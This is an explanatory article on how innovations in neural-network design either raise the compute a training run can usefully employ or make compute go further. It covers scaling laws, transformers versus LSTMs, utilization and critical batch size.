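# Innovations that make more compute usable and innovations that make compute more efficient: how each has driven AI architecture progress

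## What is the difference between making compute usable and making it go further?

Neural networks have improved since the early 2010s because developers use far more computation to train them and because researchers have found better methods. These two causes overlap, although accounts of AI progress usually count them separately. Much of the research on network design has produced *enabling innovations*, which raise the amount of computation that a training run can usefully employ. Other research has produced *efficiency multipliers*, which let a network reach the same quality with, say, half the computation. The distinction affects how much credit for an advance belongs to computing power, and what to expect if computing power stops growing.

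### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. In a language model, the function takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. Training measures the error in those probabilities by comparing them with the token that came next. It then computes the *gradient*, which describes how a small change in each parameter would change the error. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats with the next batch of text.

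The measure of error is the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over the text. Lower is better. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. He adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of modern training, which teaches models to write code or solve science problems. Most public measurements of better methods concern the first stage, pretraining, where loss is the natural measure.

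*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for it. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the gradient costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

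$$C \approx 6ND$$

for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. Frontier runs are much larger. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, relays New York Times figures of 18 quintillion operations ($1.8 \times 10^{19}$) for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion ($10^{27}$) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times per year since 2020.

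Extra compute lowers loss in a regular way, which researchers call a *scaling law*. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this form to their training runs:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would have some loss, and $E$ stands for that remainder. The other terms are the price of having a finite model and finite data. Suppose a developer divides a compute budget between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. Then both of those terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the formula collapses to one in compute alone:

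$$L = L_0 + aC^{-b}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same power law, where $L_0$ is the *irreducible loss* and $L - L_0$ is the *reducible loss*. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss falls along a straight line as compute rises, and the line's steepness, $b$, is the *scaling exponent*. Exponents are small, and Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a curve with no irreducible term, got about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11%.

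Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in model size, data or compute only when the other two are not the bottleneck. A developer who adds parameters without adding data soon gets diminishing returns. Factors outside the formula, such as memory, training time and numerical accuracy, can also become bottlenecks, so a scaling law does not guarantee that a network made a hundred times bigger will reach the loss it predicts.

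### Two network designs

Two designs recur throughout the subject: the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, and the transformer. The LSTM was the standard for language before the transformer. It processes text one token at a time, carrying along a fixed-size memory that must hold everything it retains of the earlier text. At each step it computes "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new token to write into it and how much to pass on as output. It must finish each token before starting the next. The transformer, which dates from 2017, has no running memory. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* gives every position in the text direct access to all the earlier positions. It scores how relevant each one is and takes a weighted average of what they hold. A small network then processes each position separately. During training,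 a transformer can do this for all positions at once because the whole text is known in advance.

### Going further with the same compute

The usual measure of a better method is its *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG), which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one's performance. A method that gets the same benchmark result with half the compute has a CEG of 2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from more than 200 language-model evaluations that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

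Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains "compute multipliers" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). If a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, a multiplier of 2 means that a $5 million run can produce a model that does as well. He writes that frontier companies regularly find such multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. Companies use these gains to train better models with the same money or more.

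That is why researchers speak of *effective compute*, which is the compute used times the efficiency gain of the method. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOPs with a gain of 2 counts as $2 \times 10^{24}$. Anson Ho, in a 2026 essay for the research institute Epoch AI, pictures the gain as a shift of the whole scaling curve to the left, and names rotary embeddings as an innovation that could cause such a shift. Rotary embeddings give a transformer information about the order of its tokens. Transformers could already be trained without them, but training takes somewhat less compute with them, so they are a clear example of an efficiency multiplier.

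### Making more compute usable

An enabling innovation instead raises the *usable-compute ceiling*, which is the most compute a method can use to reduce loss within a given time and on given hardware.

Numerical problems in deep networks are the clearest example of what can make added compute unusable. If each layer of a 100-layer network shrinks the signal by a tenth, the output is $0.9^{100}$ of the original, or about one part in 38,000. If each layer enlarges the signal by a tenth instead, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Gradients shrink or grow in the same way as they travel back through the layers, so the early layers receive updates that are either too small to change them much or so large that training breaks down. Adding layers and chips makes this worse. *Normalization*, one of several remedies, rescales the numbers inside the network to a steady size at each layer, so the developer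 can keep adding layers and benefit from them.

The value of raising the ceiling on how much compute a method can use depends on how much compute is available. Suppose that a method stops improving beyond $10^{21}$ FLOPs and that a company has $10^{23}$. An efficiency multiplier of 3 that leaves the ceiling in place makes the usable $10^{21}$ equivalent to $3 \times 10^{21}$. An enabling innovation that raises the ceiling to at least $10^{23}$ lets the company use a hundred times as much compute. A university group with only $10^{20}$ FLOPs would gain more from the multiplier, which still gives it a factor of 3, because it has too little compute to reach even the original ceiling.

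### Where the distinction comes from

The idea of an enabling innovation came from people who ran large training jobs, well before anybody tried to measure it. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel about working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu from 2014. The experiments there were simple and involved adding layers to a recurrent network, training it for longer, and using new data with less repetition. Results improved consistently, and Amodei later saw the same pattern in other fields. He concluded that models learn if "you get the obstacles out of their way", which means giving them good data and enough room to operate in, and not doing "something stupid like condition them badly numerically".

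In a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei revisited an internal document from 2017. "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" argued that clever new techniques matter very little and that about seven things matter a lot. Five of them were raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. The last two concerned normalization and conditioning, which let compute flow through a network without numerical problems. Amodei still holds the hypothesis. It is one practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but on this view design techniques are useful mainly because they remove obstacles to using compute.

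For language models the obstacles can be spelled out as five conditions, and all five have to hold at once before scaling works:

1. *The objective* must go on rewarding a better grasp of the data. Predicting the next token does, since there is always some rarer pattern left to exploit. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can succeed while ignoring most of what is in the picture.
2. *The data* must contain structure that a bigger model can still learn. A small network exhausts a collection of handwritten digits, and a file of random numbers has nothing in it to learn at any size.
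3. *The architecture* must be able to represent that structure, and it must stay numerically stable as it gets wider and deeper, so that useful gradients reach most of its parameters.
4. *The optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters, must keep lowering the loss through a long run, with sensible settings for things like the size of each step.
5. *The engineering* must hold up: enough chips, software that spreads the work across them, a steady supply of data, and ways to catch faults early.

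All five conditions must be met at once, so fixing one may show no benefit while another is still unmet. This would explain why the field took so long to discover scaling, although making a network bigger is about the easiest experiment there is. People tried it, but the results were disappointing because another condition was unmet. On this view, the scaling era began when all five were met, and it lasts only as long as engineers keep meeting them at each new size. By 2020, language models met the conditions well enough for Kaplan and colleagues to report some trends that ran smoothly over more than seven orders of magnitude.

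The optimizer is the entry most open to dispute. Practitioners often credit Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, with making large runs possible where plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would have stalled. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the two at several scales and finds what looks like a constant advantage for Adam, as with an ordinary efficiency multiplier. However, its transformers had at most about 29 million parameters, so the comparison would not have detected a ceiling on SGD at much larger sizes.

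Patel and Han (2026) give the bluntest version of the enabling view in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. They measured only a modest efficiency gain from six years of published model designs, and argue that the designs' main contribution was instead "making larger amounts of compute usable in the first place". As models, clusters and training runs grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth run out, and training becomes very slow. In their account, much of model research has gone into easing these limits. Their examples include better placement of normalization; FlashAttention, which computes attention with less traffic to and from the chip's memory; and the mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The argument is plausible, but it is their interpretation of the small gain they measured, and their own training runs were too small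 to test it.

### Innovations that do both, and gains that grow

Some innovations both make compute usable and make it go further. Patel and Han list normalization and mixtures of experts among the innovations that made compute usable. Gundlach and colleagues count the same two as efficiency multipliers. They measured a gain of less than 2 for normalization in their own tests on a small transformer, and took a gain of 2 for mixtures of experts from earlier literature. These claims are compatible. A shallow network without normalization still trains, only more slowly, so comparing it with a normalized one shows a modest multiplier. A much deeper network may not train at all without normalization. "Enabling" and "efficient" therefore describe what an innovation does at a particular scale, and a small multiplier in a small experiment does not rule out a large effect on how much compute can be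 used.

A third case is the *scale-dependent multiplier*, whose advantage at equal compute grows with the amount of compute. The new method's line on the scaling plot is steeper than the old one's, so the compute-equivalent gain is not a single number. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared LSTMs with transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss (3.4, after an adjustment for the irreducible part), and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 2.5. Amodei had made the same point informally in 2023, saying that with an LSTM "the slope would be different".

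A scale-dependent multiplier is easily mistaken for an enabling innovation, because either can make little difference in a small experiment and a decisive difference in a large one. They differ in whether the old method keeps improving with more compute. If the new method only improves faster with compute, the old one also keeps improving, and a developer with enough extra compute can still use it to match any given result. Above a usable-compute ceiling, more compute no longer improves the old method.

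## How can the two kinds be told apart?

A single compute-equivalent gain, such as "3×", does not show which kind of innovation produced it. The gain has to be known at several budgets, so Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, $f(C)$. The new method needs only $C/f(C)$ to reach the same loss as the old method with compute $C$. If $f(10^{20}) = 4$, for example, the new method needs $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs to match the old one at $10^{20}$.

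### Three shapes of the gain

Suppose that both methods follow scaling laws with the same irreducible loss. The old method's reducible loss is $aC^{-b}$ and the new method's is $a'C^{-b'}$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/b'} C^{\,1-b/b'}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and $f$ is constant. The new scaling line runs parallel to the old one, which indicates an ordinary efficiency multiplier. One experiment at one size would be enough to find the constant, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the experimenter would have to know beforehand that the gain was constant.

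If the new exponent is larger, $f$ grows with compute, and the innovation is a scale-dependent multiplier. With $b = 0.06$ and $b' = 0.08$, the gain grows as the fourth root of $C$, so a gain of 2 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs becomes 20 at $10^{22}$. Anyone who quotes such a gain needs to specify the budget and which method it refers to. The figure of 20 applies when the old method has $10^{22}$ FLOPs. If the new method has $10^{22}$, the old one needs about $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ to match it, and the gain is 54. Gains can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at small budgets but became less useful at larger ones, until it was best not to filter.

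The third shape appears when the old method's loss plateaus. Doubling its compute then leaves its loss unchanged, so the new method needs no more compute than before to match it, and $f$ doubles. On logarithmic axes, $f$ rises with a slope of exactly 1. A steeper scaling line alone always gives a slope below 1, because the old method still improves with extra compute. For any loss below the old method's plateau, $f$ is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues mention this as an edge case in which the old method would informally need "infinite" compute.

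Real measurements are harder to read than this, because a curve that has nearly flattened looks much like one that has flattened completely, and because poor settings can cause a plateau. In an example from *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), an image-recognition network trained on a short schedule, which cut the step size early, reached good accuracy sooner but finished well below the same network trained on a longer schedule. An experimenter who had tried only the short schedule might have blamed the network for the plateau. The strength of a claim that an old method has a ceiling therefore depends on how thoroughly the method was tuned. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain SGD at batch sizes above 128, but they do not rule out that better settings exist.

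The range of compute tested also matters. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments at no more than about $10^{18}$ FLOPs and extrapolated to $10^{23}$. A gain that grows steadily over the tested range may level off or grow faster in the five orders of magnitude beyond it.

### A growing gain from the same network

A gain can grow with scale even when nobody changes the network. The best-documented case is how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised them to put most extra compute into parameters, so that with compute $C$, parameters grow as $C^{0.73}$ and tokens as $C^{0.27}$. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, who named their model Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the earlier result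 to the small models it used, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a warmup period (the initial phase in which the step size rises) that was the same length for every run.

To estimate how much the mistake raises loss, Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula was correct and applied it to both allocations. At $10^{23}$ FLOPs, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The larger model has far too little training data. Its reducible loss is about 0.43, of which 0.37 comes from limited data, compared with a total of about 0.32 for the smaller model.

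The resulting gain is about 1.5 at $10^{17}$ FLOPs, falls to 1.0 near $10^{19}$, then rises to 1.8 at $10^{21}$ and 7.3 at $10^{23}$. The two rules agree near $10^{19}$, so a test at that size would have shown no benefit from switching.

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the loss formula stay the same because the architecture and the data have not changed. Under the Kaplan rule, the curve bends because the loss from too few parameters shrinks much faster than the loss from too little data. At large compute budgets, the loss from too little data dominates, and the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore describe the shift as scale-dependent but "not a simple exponent change".

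The Chinchilla rule is also not an enabling innovation, because a developer who kept to the Kaplan rule would still get a lower loss from every increase in compute, and could match the Chinchilla rule's results by using more compute. The calculation gives the possible saving, which is not necessarily what the field saved. For many models, only the developer knows which rule, if either, it followed.

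### A simple model of a ceiling

A toy model makes the contrast with an enabling innovation easier to see. It is an illustration with round numbers and has no data behind it. Let $m$ be a method's efficiency multiplier and $K$ its usable-compute ceiling. Effective compute is then

$$E = m \times \min(\text{available compute},\ K)$$

For example, two research groups might both start with $m = 1$ and a ceiling of $K = 10^{19}$ FLOPs. One triples $m$ without changing $K$, while the other raises $K$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs without changing $m$.

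| Available compute (FLOPs) | Effective compute at the start | With $m$ tripled | With $K$ raised to $10^{23}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | $10^{18}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| $10^{19}$ | $10^{19}$ | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{19}$ |
| $10^{20}$ | $10^{19}$ | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| $10^{22}$ | $10^{19}$ | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| $10^{24}$ | $10^{19}$ | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{23}$ |

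Tripling $m$ gives a gain of a factor of 3 at every budget. Raising the ceiling gives no gain at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, but a factor of 1,000 at $10^{22}$. The two gains are equal at $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. A developer with $10^{22}$ FLOPs who adopts both gains a factor of 3,000.

Real ceilings are less sharp than this, and $K$ rarely depends on the method alone. A network that has to process text strictly in order may be able to use only a limited number of operations per second, however many chips the cluster has. Its ceiling is then ten times higher for a ten-month run than for a one-month run, but a longer run does not help a network whose gradients explode.

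### Equal operations or equal resources

In the toy model, the method with the higher ceiling has the same $m$ as the original, so the two have the same effective compute and reach the same loss whenever they use the same number of FLOPs. Their curves of loss against FLOPs used coincide up to $10^{19}$, where the original's curve ends. A researcher who compares them at equal FLOPs used will always find a gain of exactly 1, even though the higher ceiling gives a developer with $10^{22}$ FLOPs a thousand times more effective compute.

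To detect an enabling innovation, researchers therefore need to hold fixed a developer's number of chips, deadline or budget. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak rate of $10^{15}$ operations per second each could perform about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in ten days. A method with a *utilization* of 4%, meaning that the chips spend 4% of their peak rate on the model's own operations, gets $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs from them. A method with a utilization of 40% gets ten times as many from the same chips in the same time.

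Utilization also gives a way to separate the two effects. If both methods train to the same loss on the same chips, the ratio of their training times is

$$\frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}} = f \times \frac{u_{\text{new}}}{u_{\text{old}}}$$

where $u$ is utilization. The first factor is the saving in operations, and the second is the gain from keeping the chips busier.

FlashAttention, which reduces traffic to and from a chip's memory, shows how much the two factors can differ. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found that it cut training time for small language models from 484 to 320 minutes, a factor of 1.5, but that its compute-equivalent gain in FLOPs was about 1. An early version of the paper put that gain at 0.71 to 0.81, as if FlashAttention made training worse. That version estimated FLOPs by multiplying the number of training steps by the average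 utilization. FlashAttention had raised utilization from 11.3% to 15.0%, so the formula counted the extra work the chips could now do as extra compute that training required.

FLOP counts also mislead because, as Dehghani and colleagues note, they leave out how much of a model can run in parallel and how much time the chips spend on memory access. Mixtures of experts, for instance, greatly reduce the FLOP count, but the work of sending each token to the right sub-network offsets part of the saving. In timing experiments reported in *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026), convolutional layers (the building blocks of many image networks) with identical FLOP counts did not always take the same time to run.

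Timing also has weaknesses, since it depends on the chip, the software and the programmer's skill. Dehghani and colleagues recommend keeping the hardware fixed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a public contest that does this, in which contestants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

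That 31-fold speedup mixes the two factors. Some entries, such as a new optimizer called Muon, mainly reduce the amount of training the model needs, while others, such as doing part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, mainly make the chips faster. The contest also can't show how good a model each method could eventually produce, because the starting method already reached the target. Dehghani and colleagues point out more generally that a method may reach one quality level twice as fast as another method but never reach a slightly higher level.

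To separate all three shapes, researchers could train both methods at several chip-hour budgets, tune each with equal care, and record the FLOPs used and the loss. An efficiency multiplier would appear as a constant saving in FLOPs, and a scale-dependent one as a growing saving. With an enabling innovation, the old method would stop improving as chip-hours increased, while the new one would keep improving. This test would require a lot of compute because the largest budgets have to exceed the old method's ceiling.

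### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson and colleagues proposed a different division and tried to test it. They call an advance *compute-independent* if it brings similar gains at low and high levels of compute, and *compute-dependent* if it helps little or even hurts at the low level but brings large gains at the high one. From a review of the literature, they classed layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention as compute-independent, and the transformer, mixtures of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored information among parallel copies of the attention mechanism.

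The experiments used scaled-down versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a co-author's account of the early work, describes a single model of about 165 million parameters and a combined gain of about 3.5 from the three compute-independent advances. The revised paper reports a combined gain of 3.48 on a model of about 50 million parameters and 1.80 on one of about 110 million.

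The drop fits the classification poorly, because a compute-independent gain should have stayed about the same. Two sizes so close together are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that the 3.5 figure can't be assumed to hold for a large model. The compute-dependent changes fit a little better, because they hurt the smaller model and matched the baseline on the larger one. That is the expected direction, though the experiments never reached a size at which the changes helped. Josephson concedes that the classes were based on the literature combined with small tests, and that compute-dependence is a matter of degree.

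Their distinction also differs from the one between enabling innovations and efficiency multipliers. "Compute-dependent" covers any benefit that appears at scale, including both a steeper scaling line and a higher ceiling. Their test, which compares results at two levels of compute, classifies both the same way. The category also includes benefits that have little to do with training. In the results they cite, multi-query attention barely changed training time but cut the time to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

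The "compute-independent" category includes innovations that may well make more compute usable. Layer normalization is in this category because it sped up the small networks of 2016, but normalization also helps developers train much deeper networks. FlashAttention helps at every size, but it also gets more operations out of the same chips in the same time, as an enabling innovation does.

The transformer shows how easily the two questions can be confused. Sanderson and colleagues call it compute-dependent mainly because it processes all the tokens of a text at once and so makes better use of large amounts of hardware. They estimate its gain at 20 to 50 times by dividing the FLOPs that earlier translation models needed by the FLOPs that transformers of similar quality needed. In one comparison, these were $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ and $3.3 \times 10^{18}$. A ratio of FLOPs leaves out any benefit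 from parallel processing, so the estimate does not measure their main reason for calling the transformer compute-dependent.

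## Why did training in parallel over a sequence matter?

AI chips do thousands of multiplications at once, so they are fast only when a program gives them that much independent work. A transformer can get this work from a single training text because it processes the tokens in parallel. An LSTM processes tokens in order, so it can fully use a chip only by processing many texts at once. This limited how many chips an LSTM training run could use, though less than many accounts suggest.

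### Serial and parallel training

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, write the rule by which a recurrent network updates its memory, the *hidden state*, as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the state after it. The chip can't compute $h_3$ before it has $h_2$, which in turn needs $h_1$. Because $f$ is nonlinear, there is no simple way to merge several steps into one. A text of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 steps, and the gradient then takes another 1,024 in the opposite direction.

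A chip can do part of an LSTM's work in advance. Each gate adds the product of one matrix and the current token to the product of another matrix and the previous state. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) points out that the chip can compute the first product for every token before the loop starts, because the whole text is known. Only the second product has to wait for the previous step.

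In a transformer nothing has to wait for an earlier token in the same layer. An attention layer works as follows:

1. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, which gives the token a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. One large matrix multiplication does this for all tokens.
2. It compares every query with every key by a dot product. For 1,024 tokens, this gives a table of 1,024 × 1,024 scores.
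3. A *mask* sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key belongs to a later token than the query. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the later tokens get a weight of zero.
4. Each token's output is the average of the values, using those weights.

In symbols, with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ holding the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ the length of a key, and $M$ the mask,

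$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The mask makes it possible to train on all positions together by preventing the network from looking up the token it is supposed to predict. One pass through the text gives 1,024 separate predictions, each based only on earlier tokens. The layers still run one after another, but a network has far fewer layers than a text has tokens.

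When a transformer writes new text, however, it must produce one token before starting the next, just as an LSTM does. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that the work attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent network does the same amount of work for each token however long the text is.

### The 2017 transformer paper

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and their stated motive was parallel training. They wrote that recurrent networks process a sequence in order, which rules out parallel work within a training example. This becomes critical for long texts, because memory limits how many examples a chip can process at once.

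"Attention Is All You Need" compares layer types as follows, up to constant factors. Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of each token's vector, and $k$ is the number of neighboring tokens that a convolutional layer combines.

| Layer type | Operations per layer | Serial steps | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
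| Convolutional | $k n d^2$ | constant | $\log_k n$ |

Attention needs fewer operations than recurrence when $n$ is smaller than $d$, about a tenth as many for a 50-token sentence and vectors of length 512. But a transformer also applies a small network at each position, which takes on the order of $nd^2$ operations, so its total is not much lower than a recurrent network's. The two differ more in the number of serial steps. Attention also passes signals between distant tokens through fewer operations (last column), which makes long-range patterns easier to learn.

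Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one 3.5 days. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger model scored 28.4 from English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. It scored 41.8 from English to French according to the abstract and the results table, though the running text gives 41.0.

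The paper also estimates training compute. For English to French, Google's LSTM-based system GNMT used $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs and scored 39.9, while the larger transformer used $2.3 \times 10^{19}$, about a sixth as much. Vaswani and colleagues calculated these figures by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip, rather than by counting the operations each network performed. A network that left its chips idle half the time would therefore appear to have used twice the FLOPs, so the sixfold difference reflects both fewer operations and better utilization.

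The same table shows that parallel training can't be the whole explanation. ConvS2S, a convolutional network, also handles all positions at once, yet training it on English to French took an estimated $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, slightly more than GNMT. The $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs in Sanderson and colleagues' comparison is also for an ensemble of such networks. That comparison includes no recurrent network, so it is weak evidence about the value of dropping recurrence.

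### How many texts does it take to fill a chip?

Serial training limits the number of chips that can be used, as the following example shows. At each step, a recurrent network multiplies its weights by the current state, and the chip has to load those weights from its main memory. Each weight takes up 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format and is used in one multiplication and one addition for each text in the batch. For a batch of $B$ texts, the chip does $2B$ operations for every 2 bytes loaded, or $B$ operations per byte.

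An Nvidia H100 can read up to 3 terabytes per second from its main memory, according to Pöppel and colleagues, and can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second. To reach that peak, it must do roughly 300 operations for each byte it reads, which means processing about 300 texts at once. With only 30 texts, loading the weights takes just as long but there is a tenth of the arithmetic, so the chip runs at about 10% of its peak.

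The usual way to use more chips is *data parallelism*, in which every chip holds a copy of the network and processes its own share of the batch. If each of a thousand chips needs 300 texts of 1,024 tokens, a single parameter update requires a batch of 300,000 texts, or about 300 million tokens. Spreading a smaller batch over the same chips would not help, because each chip would still have to load all the weights at every step.

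A transformer uses each loaded weight for all 1,024 tokens of a text at once. One text gives about 1,024 operations per byte, more than enough to fill the chip. A thousand chips then need only a thousand texts, or about 1 million tokens. (The example leaves out the time that chips spend exchanging gradients, which in practice pushes both batch sizes up.)

### How large can a batch usefully be?

A batch of 300 million tokens is a problem only if models don't train well with batches that large. Each update uses the average gradient over the batch, which is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all possible text. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate much more accurate, so training needs about half as many updates. Once the estimate is accurate, enlarging the batch further barely reduces the number of updates. The batch size at which this happens is the *critical batch size*.

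Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a standard formula for the number of training tokens $D$ needed to reach a given loss with batch size $B$:

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

Here $D_{\min}$ is the number of tokens needed with small batches. At the critical batch size, training takes twice as many tokens. Dividing both sides by $B$ gives the number of updates, $D_{\min}/B + D_{\min}/B_{\text{crit}}$. The second term doesn't shrink as the batch grows, so training needs at least $D_{\min}/B_{\text{crit}}$ updates, however many chips are used.

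Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 language models to find out how the critical batch size changes with scale. It grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and did not depend on model size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, had found nearly the same exponent with models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They define the critical size more strictly, allowing only 20% extra data, so their values are about five times smaller for the same network. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a law that separates batch size from the number of updates, and its predictions agree with Zhang and colleagues' findings.

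The formula fitted by Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for a run of 85 billion tokens. They checked this against earlier work on BERT, a transformer trained on that much text. The developers of LAMB, a large-batch optimizer, had found that going from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens per batch did not speed up training any further. At a smaller scale, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that batches of up to 2 million tokens did almost no harm in a run of 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a critical size of about 4 million.

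In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size, the largest that does not noticeably raise the loss, changes during training. They took saved copies of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each copy further with several batch sizes. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then leveled off at about 17 million tokens. Starting with small batches and enlarging them later let the researchers train the smaller model with 43% fewer updates and a slightly lower loss.

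The example's batch of 300 million tokens is far above all of these figures. With a critical size of 12 million, the recurrent network would need about 26 times as much text as with small batches. The critical size is larger for longer runs. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 118 million, and the network would need about 3.5 times as much text as with small batches. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the runs on which the formula is based, the longest of which used about 550 billion tokens.

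### Ways around the limit

Danieli and colleagues call the sequential nature of recurrent networks a "fundamental barrier to scaling". The example seems to support this claim, but it assumes a simple training setup that developers of recurrent networks could improve on in several ways.

The easiest is to train on shorter segments. In *truncated backpropagation*, the developer cuts a long text into segments and updates the parameters after each one. The hidden state carries over to the next segment, but the gradient stops at the cut. Shortening the segments from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduces the batch that a thousand chips need to about 77 million tokens, and 64-token segments reduce it to about 19 million. The network can still use information from earlier segments, but it is no longer directly trained to store information that becomes useful only after the cut.

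Another way is to stop reloading the weights. Diamos and colleagues (*Persistent RNNs*, 2016) kept the recurrent weights in the chip's registers, its fastest memory, for the whole length of a text. They reached 2.8 trillion operations per second on an Nvidia TitanX with only 4 texts per chip. They explained in a reply to reviewers, posted by the ICML conference, that this lets a total batch of 128 to 1,024 texts be spread over 32 to 256 chips. By the example's arithmetic, a batch of 1,024 texts would fill only three or four H100s.

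However, the weights have to fit. *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) puts the limit for a P100 at a simple recurrent layer of about 2,600 units. An LSTM has four recurrent matrices instead of one, so its limit would be about 1,300 units. By Pöppel and colleagues' figures, the registers of an H100 hold about 34 megabytes, enough for an LSTM layer of about 2,000 units. Wider layers fit if the developer removes most of the weights or divides the state into blocks that don't mix, but either change produces a different network. Stacking more layers is easier, because the chip can finish one layer for the whole text before it loads the next.

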